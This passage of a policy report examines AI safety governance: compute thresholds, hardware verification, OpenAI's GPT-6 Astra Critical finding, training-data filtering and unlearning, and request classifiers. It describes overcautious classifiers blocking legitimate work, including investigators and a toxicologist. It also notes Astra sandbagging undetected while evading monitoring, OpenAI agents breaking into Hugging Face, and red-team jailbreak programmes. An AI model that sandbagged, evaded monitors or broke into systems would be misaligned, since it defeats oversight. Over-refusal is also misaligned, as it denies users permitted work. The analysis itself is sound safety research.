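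They defend this with an argument about H. They write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent, and that nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system. When a miss could kill everyone, the expected-loss rule favours blocking nearly everything that might qualify, as it did in the far-right column of the filter example. They would also stop early because, once a dangerous model exists, a ban on training is no longer enough and governments would also have to control how people use the model.

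The argument depends on how likely extinction is at these scales. Someone who thinks a model trained with 2×10^24 FLOP has no realistic chance of causing extinction will count almost everything above the limit as a false block. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are both above it, and people have used them without a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues would reply that a conservative limit allows for better algorithms, and that later negotiators could change the number. They also concede that governments do not yet have the political will to agree to any of this, and suggest starting with transparency measures.

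### Checking the rule on the chip

The effectiveness of a limit on training depends on how well breaches can be detected. Detection is hard because a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one running a model to answer customers' questions, and both use the same chips.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) is an early proposal for verifying that developers comply with limits on training compute. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory. The developer would keep a log of the training run, and inspectors would rerun short segments of the training to confirm that they produced the recorded fingerprints. If somebody had secretly trained a larger model, the chips would hold fingerprints that didn't match the log of any permitted run. The scheme fails if the developer owns chips that the inspectors don't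 know about.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enforcing the rule in hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the parts. A separate "guarantee processor" would receive measurements of the AI chip's work and compare them with the rules in force. A secure enclosure would protect the equipment from tampering. The designs also cover the network connection, because a large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. If chips could join a cluster only through an encrypted, approved connection, the guarantee processors could add up the operations of the whole cluster and stop the training run at the limit, or require a licence to continue.

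These checks would measure the amount of training but not what the model was trained to do. They could not distinguish a weather model from an equally large model that writes attack code. Better hardware would therefore make a compute threshold harder to evade but no more precise, unless licensing authorities also considered each model's purpose.

Most of this does not exist yet. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists operation counting and licensing as possible uses for such modules, but describes the modules as still conceptual. Scher and colleagues also consider remote checks to be at an early stage. Their draft relies at first on inspectors with ongoing physical access to the chips, who would start by determining whether a chip is training a new model or running an old one. They insist on locating chips that companies already own, because owners could refuse the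 software update if nobody could find their chips.

### If-then commitments

A capability threshold doesn't erode as a computing threshold does, because a model that can build a weapon crosses it regardless of how much computation was used to train the model. In an if-then commitment, the threshold is the "if" and the required safeguards are the "then". To apply such a commitment, somebody has to define the capability, test for it, decide whether the results show that the model has crossed the threshold, and check that the safeguards are good enough.

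Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published frameworks of this type. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 with AI Safety Levels, modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, in three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
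| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle of a biological threat unaided |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws across many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal |
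| AI self-improvement | Is worth a skilled mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Before release, a model that reaches High needs safeguards against severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development. According to the framework's table, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

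The process starts with automated tests, each with a score that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed a threshold. The testers report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper testing, such as attacks by experts or outside tests. It then assesses a second report, on the safeguards, and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

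No law required this procedure when OpenAI wrote it. In May 2026 the company also published a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how parts of its practice fit California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical. On 7 August, the company had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that early tests and expert assessments meant it could no longer rule out a Critical level in cybersecurity, a view it had reached only the night before. Without waiting for a final decision, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and had monitors watch Astra's actions in training and testing.

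OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company made its final determination on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen the answers in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a web page's code. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

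Experts then had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system. When the browser opened a file Astra had prepared, the attack escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

OpenAI's definition calls for exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems, while the post describes a browser, its code engine and an operating system. No formula determines whether these examples meet the definition. The Safety Advisory Group may weigh all the available evidence, so OpenAI was free to use its judgement, and it chose the cautious option. A company that wanted to avoid the designation could have cited the word "many" as a reason to wait.

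The "then" half of the commitment is harder to follow. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. OpenAI paused only some of Astra's training for two weeks, continued smaller work under tighter controls, and restarted its large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it published the Critical finding and, in the same post, concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. It released the model two days later.

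If the promise to halt applies from the first serious suspicion, OpenAI only partly kept it. If it applies from the formal finding, there was nothing left to halt, because the company had already chosen its safeguards by then. According to the post, these safeguards must stop malicious users and contain harmful actions by the model itself, but it gives no threshold for success at either.

Jailbreak tests give some evidence on misuse. Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. There is no matching figure for how much legitimate work the new safeguards interrupt, although OpenAI expected them to cause more friction than it wanted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could stop long-running tasks and work unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT and Codex users might be able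 to review a flagged action and continue, but for software connected directly to the model, the task would end.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests. OpenAI tested the model alone, without the system-level safeguards that can also stop a task. The threshold applied to Astra as a whole, so a precaution against hacking could also interrupt unrelated work, such as accounting. OpenAI reduced this disruption by initially limiting the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and giving everyone else a more restricted model.

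### Objections to capability thresholds

Critics objected to OpenAI's framework well before Astra. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the company for not committing to a particular level of assurance and for not having worked out what to do at Critical. The first criticism still stands, because safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient. The EU's ban on harmful image models has a similar gap.

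OpenAI argues that no single test deserves that much trust, so a committee should weigh all the evidence. The ExploitBench result supports this, because a fixed pass mark would have treated the score as proof even though the model may have memorised the answers. But outsiders can't check a committee's overall impression the way they can check a score. A standard could keep the committee's judgement and still require the developer to publish in advance which results would count as crossing the threshold and how often the safeguards may fail.

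In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi objects that OpenAI's framework covers only specific dangers that somebody has already named and can measure. OpenAI requires a danger to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Such narrow criteria help prevent harmless capabilities from being restricted on vague suspicion, but they also leave gaps. For example, in 2025 OpenAI gave nuclear weapons a lower status than its three main areas, partly because it could not fully study them without classified information. This limit on OpenAI's testing does not reduce the danger from nuclear weapons.

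Tests may also understate what a model can do. Testers may not find the right instructions, or a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without detection when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI tries to compensate by testing versions that rarely refuse, with the best tools available, and by treating the result as a lower bound on the model's ability.

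The problem mainly weakens findings that a model falls short of a threshold. Astra did break out of the browser, so that finding stands even if tests can understate capability. The announcement of 7 August sensibly treated "cannot rule out" as enough reason to act, instead of waiting for proof. As a result, some models will carry safeguards they do not need until better tests show that they fall below the threshold.

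The most serious objection is that a company can change the commitment when it becomes expensive. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must confirm the release, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the rival, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met these conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision split safety experts, some of whom praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

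Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that if one careful company pauses, less careful ones can take the lead. Scher and colleagues accept a similar premise about countries. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

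Even so, six months is much longer than the few weeks OpenAI spent strengthening its controls for Astra. An exception for companies without a significant lead could also cover nearly every company in a close race, which is when a pause would matter most.

Developers can answer that they still slow down in practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) points to the company's pauses in training and to GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor that the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It accepted these burdens though no law required them, but it chose when each pause began and ended. A standard that applied to all the leading developers would weaken the argument about rivals, at least for rivals in countries that enforced it.

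## Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with its hacking ability intact and relied on safeguards to keep most users from accessing that ability. A developer can instead try to prevent a model from learning a dangerous ability, or remove it before release. Data filtering removes texts on the dangerous subject from the training data. Unlearning adjusts a trained model's parameters until it answers badly on that subject. With both methods, the developer hopes to preserve the model's other abilities.

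### Why open-weight models depend on it

A company that runs a model on its own computers can screen requests and ban suspicious accounts, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can delete the screening program. They can also fine-tune the model, training it further on texts of their choice until it stops refusing. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" to remove the safeguards of the open-weight models it tested. She adds that getting information is one small step towards a biological attack, because the attacker must still obtain materials and build, test and release the agent.

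Banning open-weight models would avoid the problem but also block many safe uses. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate, the safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus misclassified their reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The staff used open-weight models instead. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models.

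Open-weight models are also close behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent ones performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A dangerous ability that a company keeps behind safeguards today may be available for download within a year. The downloaded model can be safe only if its parameters lack that ability.

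Safeguards are rarest among specialised biological models, which learn from data such as protein sequences. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports safeguards on 95 percent of frontier language models but only 1.4 percent of biological models that are not language models.

### How a filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that screens training data for dual-use biology. The researchers used a language model to extract terms that seldom occur in ordinary text from 15,231 scientific papers on the subject. A second check reduced the list to 6,178 terms. A program then compared every training document with the list and kept any document with fewer than two of the terms, which cleared about 92 percent of the main training data with very little computation.

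A word list flags many harmless documents. This one includes "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", a birth defect. It caught 98 percent of the relevant documents in a test, but 56 percent of the documents it flagged in the more varied of two test sets were harmless.

The second step was therefore a classifier, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It scored how likely each flagged document was to be about the unwanted subject, and the program removed documents that scored above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the two steps together removed 0.94 percent of the main training documents. The word list alone would have removed 8.42 percent, so the classifier kept about eight of every nine flagged documents in the training data.

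O'Brien and colleagues mostly used a much stricter cut-off of 0.0105. If the scores are accurate probabilities, this cut-off minimizes expected loss when keeping a dangerous document does about 94 times as much harm as losing a harmless one.

The researchers then trained models from scratch on the filtered data, and one on the unfiltered data for comparison. All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, so differences in their scores could not come from size or amount of training. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation.

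### What *Deep Ignorance* found

O'Brien and colleagues tested for dangerous knowledge with biology questions from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public benchmark. The questions cover knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Each has four answers, so random guessing scores 25 percent, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, which makes the original benchmark a poor measure of knowledge. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

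The table compares the unfiltered model with two filtered ones. For the first, documents were removed using the word list alone. For the second, the classifier also checked the documents that the word list flagged in the last stage of training, which uses more specialised texts. This reduced the share of documents removed in that stage from 9.36 percent to 4.96 percent.

| Score (percent) | Unfiltered | Word list only | Classifier in last stage |
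|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat questions, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Biothreat questions, answers rated separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, questions on 57 school and professional subjects | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

With the word-list filter, the model scored no better than guessing when answers were rated separately. On the multiple-choice version, it kept more than half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models can still exploit patterns in multiple-choice questions, but the result leaves some doubt about how much knowledge the filter removed. The higher general average in the last column comes almost entirely from one test, predicting the final word of a passage, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

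The figures for general knowledge are stronger evidence that filtering preserves knowledge of history or law than that it preserves knowledge of medicine. O'Brien and colleagues measured harmless biology with school and college questions, leaving out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap too much with the biothreat questions. A vaccine researcher would need those subjects. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates misuse at Google DeepMind, told The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. A filter that removes this information removes it for everyone who uses the model.

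Anthropic's researchers got a similar result for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering pretraining data cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 percent relative to random guessing, while preserving beneficial capabilities.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* also kept their low scores through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the removed subject, using about 300 million tokens. This was more than ten times as long as models with the best alternative safeguard. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not bring back any of the knowledge. Companies routinely adapt open-weight models to their own documents, so a safeguard that disappeared when they did so would fail even without an attacker.

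Filtering did not stop a model from using information that somebody gave it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on biothreat questions. A model that can search the web could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search, so the model would add little. That argument works for a fact that anyone can look up, but it is weaker if the model can combine many scattered papers better than the person could.

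### Unlearning after training

Filtering only helps if the developer decides on it before training. Once a model is finished, the developer can either retrain it at full cost or try unlearning. In 2024, Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues published an influential unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), together with the WMDP benchmark.

RMU works on activations, the numbers that a model computes internally between reading a text and producing an answer. The developer trains the model on hazardous and harmless texts, and the training program tries to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over the texts:

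‖a(hazardous) − c·u‖² + α·‖a(harmless) − a₀(harmless)‖²

Here a is the activations of the model in training, a₀ is those of the original model, u is a fixed random direction and c sets its strength. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous texts towards the random direction, so that the rest of the model receives noise. The second penalises any change in the activations for harmless texts. The weight α balances the two terms, and a higher value preserves more legitimate knowledge but also more dangerous knowledge.

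Later research showed that such changes are shallow. O'Brien and colleagues cite a series of studies in which at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning undid the existing methods. They quote one explanation, that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain in the model, and more fine-tuning removes it. They also tested circuit breaking, a newer method that also scrambles activations on harmful texts. Before any further changes to the model, it worked about as well as filtering, but it quickly lost its effect when they fine-tuned the model, even on unrelated articles.

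Unlike filtering, circuit breaking also made models worse at using dangerous information in a supplied passage. Combining the two therefore covered more kinds of attack than either did alone. No combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied information.

### The 2026 study of protein models

AISI and its partners tested whether filtering works for biological models, and whether it works better in larger ones. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. The models used the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of models that learn to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences.

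At each size, they compared an unfiltered model with filtered ones. The narrowest filter excluded the proteins of viruses that infect humans, 0.11 percent of the entries. The widest excluded all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8 percent. They then tested the models on three tasks: filling in hidden parts of a sequence, predicting the effects of mutations, and predicting which parts of a protein touch each other despite being far apart in the sequence.

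Filtering viral proteins out of the training data limited the models' abilities on those proteins while largely preserving their abilities on others. Maiwald and colleagues compared each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory results, using a correlation on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Growing from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved the unfiltered model's correlation on viral proteins by 0.196, but the filtered model's by only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, the two improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231. Filtering also left the ability to fill in non-viral sequences almost unchanged at every size, and made the largest models slightly better at predicting contacts in non-viral proteins.

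The losses varied widely between viruses. For the largest model trained without viral proteins, the retrovirus family accounted for about 77.5 percent of the loss in filling in sequences. The loss in predicting mutations was also largest for retroviruses. There was almost no loss for the family that includes influenza, and the large drop for flaviviruses rests on only three sets of laboratory results, too few to be sure. A filter could therefore pass a test on viruses in general and still have little effect on the ones that worry a regulator most. The study also used only one training run for each model and measured prediction, which is several steps away from the ability to cause harm.

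Fine-tuning on the removed families restored almost all of the lost performance at every model size. This cost the most for the 3-billion-parameter model, at between $47 and $79 of computing time. Training that model from scratch took about 5.7×10^21 FLOP by the formula 6·N·D, so undoing the filter took at most 0.4 percent as much computation. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

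Some of the ability came back even without the removed data. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only closed 63 percent of its original gap to the unfiltered model in predicting viral mutations. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, training on unrelated encyclopedia articles restored none of the lost ability, perhaps because those articles are much further from biothreat questions than non-viral proteins are from viral ones.

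Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing time for someone who already had suitable texts. O'Brien and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that obtaining the texts would be the main obstacle. Producing the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble. The argument is plausible for knowledge that only specialists can recognise, but weak for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are public.

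*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also found that fine-tuning could sometimes restore excluded knowledge quickly, and that a model's internal representations may already contain dual-use signals. It reports that knowledge generalised more broadly than Maiwald and colleagues found. In their work, filtering out some viral families mostly affected only those families. If Maiwald and colleagues are right, restricting access to the most dangerous data would help, because a model could not easily make up for the missing data with data on other viruses.

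AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing a model's parameters. The two studies support filtering as a way to reduce what a model offers an ordinary user, but they don't justify assuming that a competent group would be unable to add the missing knowledge.

### Facts and general skills

Filtering works best on knowledge that appears in a small share of the training documents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast such knowledge with tendencies, such as writing abusive text, that do not depend on precise facts. In earlier experiments by other researchers, removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made models easier to prompt into giving harmful answers.

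Knowledge of how to attack software is harder to remove selectively than knowledge of a particular biological virus. The details of a virus may appear in a few thousand papers, but the skills needed to attack software appear throughout ordinary programming texts. Repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it and working out what input triggers it. Removing every text that teaches these steps would leave a model that could not maintain software. If a filter removed only hacking manuals, the model would still program well and might rediscover many of the attacks.

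This argument is based on how the skills overlap. The filtering experiments above can't settle it because they tested knowledge of biology and weapons, but one newer method offers some evidence against it. AE Studio (2026), a company that worked with Anthropic's researchers, says in a press release that their method, GRAM, trains a model to keep subjects such as advanced virology and cyberattack techniques in separate modules. The developer removes those modules before releasing the model and could keep the complete version for trusted users. According to AE Studio, the model's other abilities stayed intact, and the removed knowledge stayed out even when simulated attackers tried to train it back in.

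If independent tests confirm this, known attack techniques may be separable from programming after all. The model might still be able to find new flaws, though. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the underlying research covered models of up to 5 billion parameters, which are probably far too small to do what Astra did to the Chrome browser. For now, a standard could reasonably require removing knowledge of narrow subjects in biology and chemistry, but it would have to control cyber abilities by other means.

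### What a standard could require

A standard that relied on removal would need three numbers: how much dangerous knowledge must go, how much neighbouring knowledge the model may lose, and how much effort it must take to reverse the removal. The removal achieved can be written as

R = (s₀ − s₁) / (s₀ − g)

where s₀ is the score of an unfiltered comparison model, s₁ is the score of the model for release, and g is the score from guessing. Complete removal gives R = 1. The *Deep Ignorance* model with the word list reached about 1.05 on separately rated answers, slightly below guessing, and 0.42 on multiple choice. A standard that named a target but left the developer to choose the test would therefore mean very little.

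A draft clause with invented limits might read as follows:

- **Removal:** On each listed dangerous subject, R shall be at least 0.9, on questions that the developer has not seen and that a model cannot answer from their wording alone.
- **Legitimate knowledge:** On each listed neighbouring subject, including virology and vaccine design, the score shall fall by no more than 2 percentage points.
- **Durability:** Independent testers who spend up to $10,000 on further training shall not restore more than half of what the developer removed. They shall try both material on the removed subject and ordinary material.

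The second requirement should put the burden of proof on the developer, because a small test may show no significant loss only because it is too small to detect one. Maiwald and colleagues set a margin and showed that the change on non-viral sequences was statistically within it. A standard could use this method and require a separate result for each subject, so that good scores in law don't hide a loss in medicine.

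Developers can afford to train a small model both with and without filtering and compare the two, but few would train a frontier model twice. They could instead train smaller pairs and estimate the effect at full size. In the protein study, both the effect of filtering and the effort needed to reverse it grew with model size, so small pairs might understate them. Other designs may behave differently, so a prudent standard would still set absolute limits on the final model's scores.

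On the published figures, the *Deep Ignorance* model with the word list would fail the first requirement on multiple choice, and the protein models would fail the third by a factor of more than a hundred. Until a method passed, a strict durability requirement would in practice stop the open release of any model whose training data had to be filtered in this way. This would badly hurt the researchers and defenders who rely on open weights. The expected-loss rule justifies such a strict requirement only for subjects where a miss could be catastrophic and the unfiltered model would substantially help an attacker. For lesser dangers, a standard could drop the third requirement and accept removal that deters casual misuse.

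Disclosure would be much less burdensome. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers mention filtering their training data, but none says precisely what it removed, how much, by what method, or how it measured the result. A standard could require anyone who cites filtering as a safeguard to disclose all four.

The durability limit also needs a margin for falling retraining costs, since nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. If the cost of retraining falls by two-thirds each year, a removal that costs $90,000 to reverse at release will cost $10,000 to reverse two years later.

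## Blocking dangerous requests while a model runs

A company that runs a model on its own computers can leave dangerous knowledge in the model and use a filter to decide, request by request, whether to give it to a user. If the filter is too strict or too loose, the company can change it quickly.

### The path of a single request

Suppose somebody asks a chat service how to purify a restricted chemical. Before the main model answers, an input classifier, usually a smaller language model, scores how likely the request is to be harmful. The company blocks any request that scores above a cut-off. If the request passes, the main model may still decline, because its developer trained it to refuse such questions. If the model starts to answer, an output classifier reads the answer as it appears and can stop it mid-sentence.

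In account-level monitoring, the company reviews what a customer has asked over days or weeks and can suspend accounts that show a worrying pattern. Slower checks are useful here because a check that finishes after the user has read one answer can still stop the next. *Exstill* (2026) reports that OpenAI sometimes runs its Safety Reasoner, which reasons about whether a text is dangerous, alongside the conversation so that users don't have to wait for it.

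When a classifier flags a request, the company can refuse, end the session or pass the request to a weaker model. In Claude Fable 5, the public version of a model Anthropic released in June 2026, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers requests that the cyber classifiers flag. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. A fallback lowers B, the harm from a false block, because the user loses only the difference between the two models. With a hard stop, the user can lose much more than one answer. A pseudonymous tester, seconds0, found that a blocked question in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, returned an error, and warned that one such error could halt a job shared among several AI agents.

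### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic trained classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and permitted subjects. For chemistry, it lists scaling up the production of restricted chemicals as forbidden and explaining high-school chemistry as permitted. A language model without safety training wrote example requests and answers for both kinds of subject. The researchers then used automated methods to translate, reword and disguise these examples and to generate attacks, and they added harmless conversations.

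Including examples from the permitted list improved the classifiers' resistance to attack by over 40 percent. Sharma and colleagues think this is because a classifier that recognises harmless requests more reliably can use a stricter cut-off without blocking more of them.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. About 183 of them actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Nobody submitted a method that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary requests, which would have made it useless as a product.

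The researchers then built a more practical version, limited to chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. It cut the attacks' success rate from 86 percent to less than 5 percent. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 ordinary ones. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the earlier version, not the one with the 0.38-point increase.

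*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that evaluates each answer together with the request that prompted it. To save computation, it first applies a probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the main model has already computed. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the probe's score with the classifier's.

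| | 2025 prototype | 2025 practical version | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testing | About 4,720 hours | None aimed at this version | 1,736 hours |
| Result | No method answered all ten questions | Over 95 percent of automated attacks blocked | One serious flaw in about 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44 percent | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 0.05 percent |
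| Added computing cost | Higher than the practical version | 23.7 percent | Roughly 1 percent |

According to *Exstill*, the last figure is Anthropic's estimate for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The fall in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 percent of traffic overstates the new design's improvement. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own implementation of the older design, it refused only 0.073 percent, so most of the fall came from other changes. The evidence that the new system resists attacks better is also weak. At the older design's rate of serious flaws, testers would have found three or four in 198,000 attempts on average, but would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The saving in computation is much clearer, and it matters for a standard because a safeguard that needs little computation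 is easier to require of everyone.

Experts still found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the 2026 system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records universal jailbreaks in every system the institute tested. But finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on a model released six months earlier. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying that differences in robustness usually depend on how much effort and money a company has put into its defences. If so, a standard could improve robustness a good deal by requiring less careful companies to do what the more careful ones already do.

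### Why most blocked requests are innocent

Suppose a service receives ten million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifiers detect 95 percent of the harmful ones.

| False-block rate | Harmful requests stopped | Safe requests stopped | Harmful share of all stopped requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 95 | About 50,000 | About 1 in 530 |
| 0.05 percent | 95 | About 5,000 | About 1 in 54 |

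Both filters miss five harmful requests. Perfect detection would stop only those five, while the lower false-block rate spares 45,000 innocent requests. By the expected-loss rule, the filter with the higher false-block rate is better than no filter if a miss does more than about 526 times as much damage as a false block. For the filter with the lower rate, the threshold is about 53 times. Missing a request for help with a chemical weapon would easily exceed both thresholds, but missing one for help with breaking into one person's social media account might exceed only the lower one.

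These numbers also limit what a company can infer about a customer. If it suspended every account after one block, it would suspend dozens or hundreds of innocent customers for each guilty one. Waiting for several blocks wouldn't solve the problem, because false blocks aren't spread randomly among customers. A toxicologist asks about poisons every working day, so the same classifier may flag her repeatedly, until her record looks like a persistent attacker's.

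### How researchers count false blocks

The first test made for this purpose, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, that superficially resemble dangerous ones. OR-Bench extended the idea to 80,000 prompts, according to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026).

XSTest is now too easy to be informative. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models refused between 0.4 and 2.8 percent of XSTest prompts, but between 15.2 and 45.2 percent of those in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts. A company could therefore report a much lower refusal rate for the same model by choosing XSTest over FalseReject.

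The result also depends on which part of the system the testers examine. On a harder selection of OR-Bench prompts, Anthropic's classifiers blocked 17.4 percent before Claude Opus 5 could finish an answer, and the model itself refused another 6.2 percent, so testing the model alone would have missed almost three-quarters of the false blocks.

Refusals can also be hard to recognise. Some researchers search answers for typical refusal phrases. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* reports that this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8 percent across all the paper's prompts, while judging the full answers gave 20.9 percent, because the model often opened with a refusal and then helped anyway. For Opus 5, which refuses more conversationally, the phrase search gave 7.0 percent and judging the full answers gave 11.5 percent. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) had human graders count an answer as a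 refusal if it looked helpful but withheld the core of what the user asked for.

Companies publish their own figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In 2025, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 percent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.05 percent for Sonnet 4.5, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*. The 2026 reports are harder to summarise in one number:

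- Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.
- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests. Mythos 5.1 is the version with looser safeguards for approved users. The public gets Fable 5.1, whose classifiers Anthropic expects to go on blocking some harmless work.
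- Anthropic said that the classifiers on Opus 5 would trigger 85 percent less often. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, adds that classifiers had interfered with 42 percent of one benchmark and now interfered with 5 percent.

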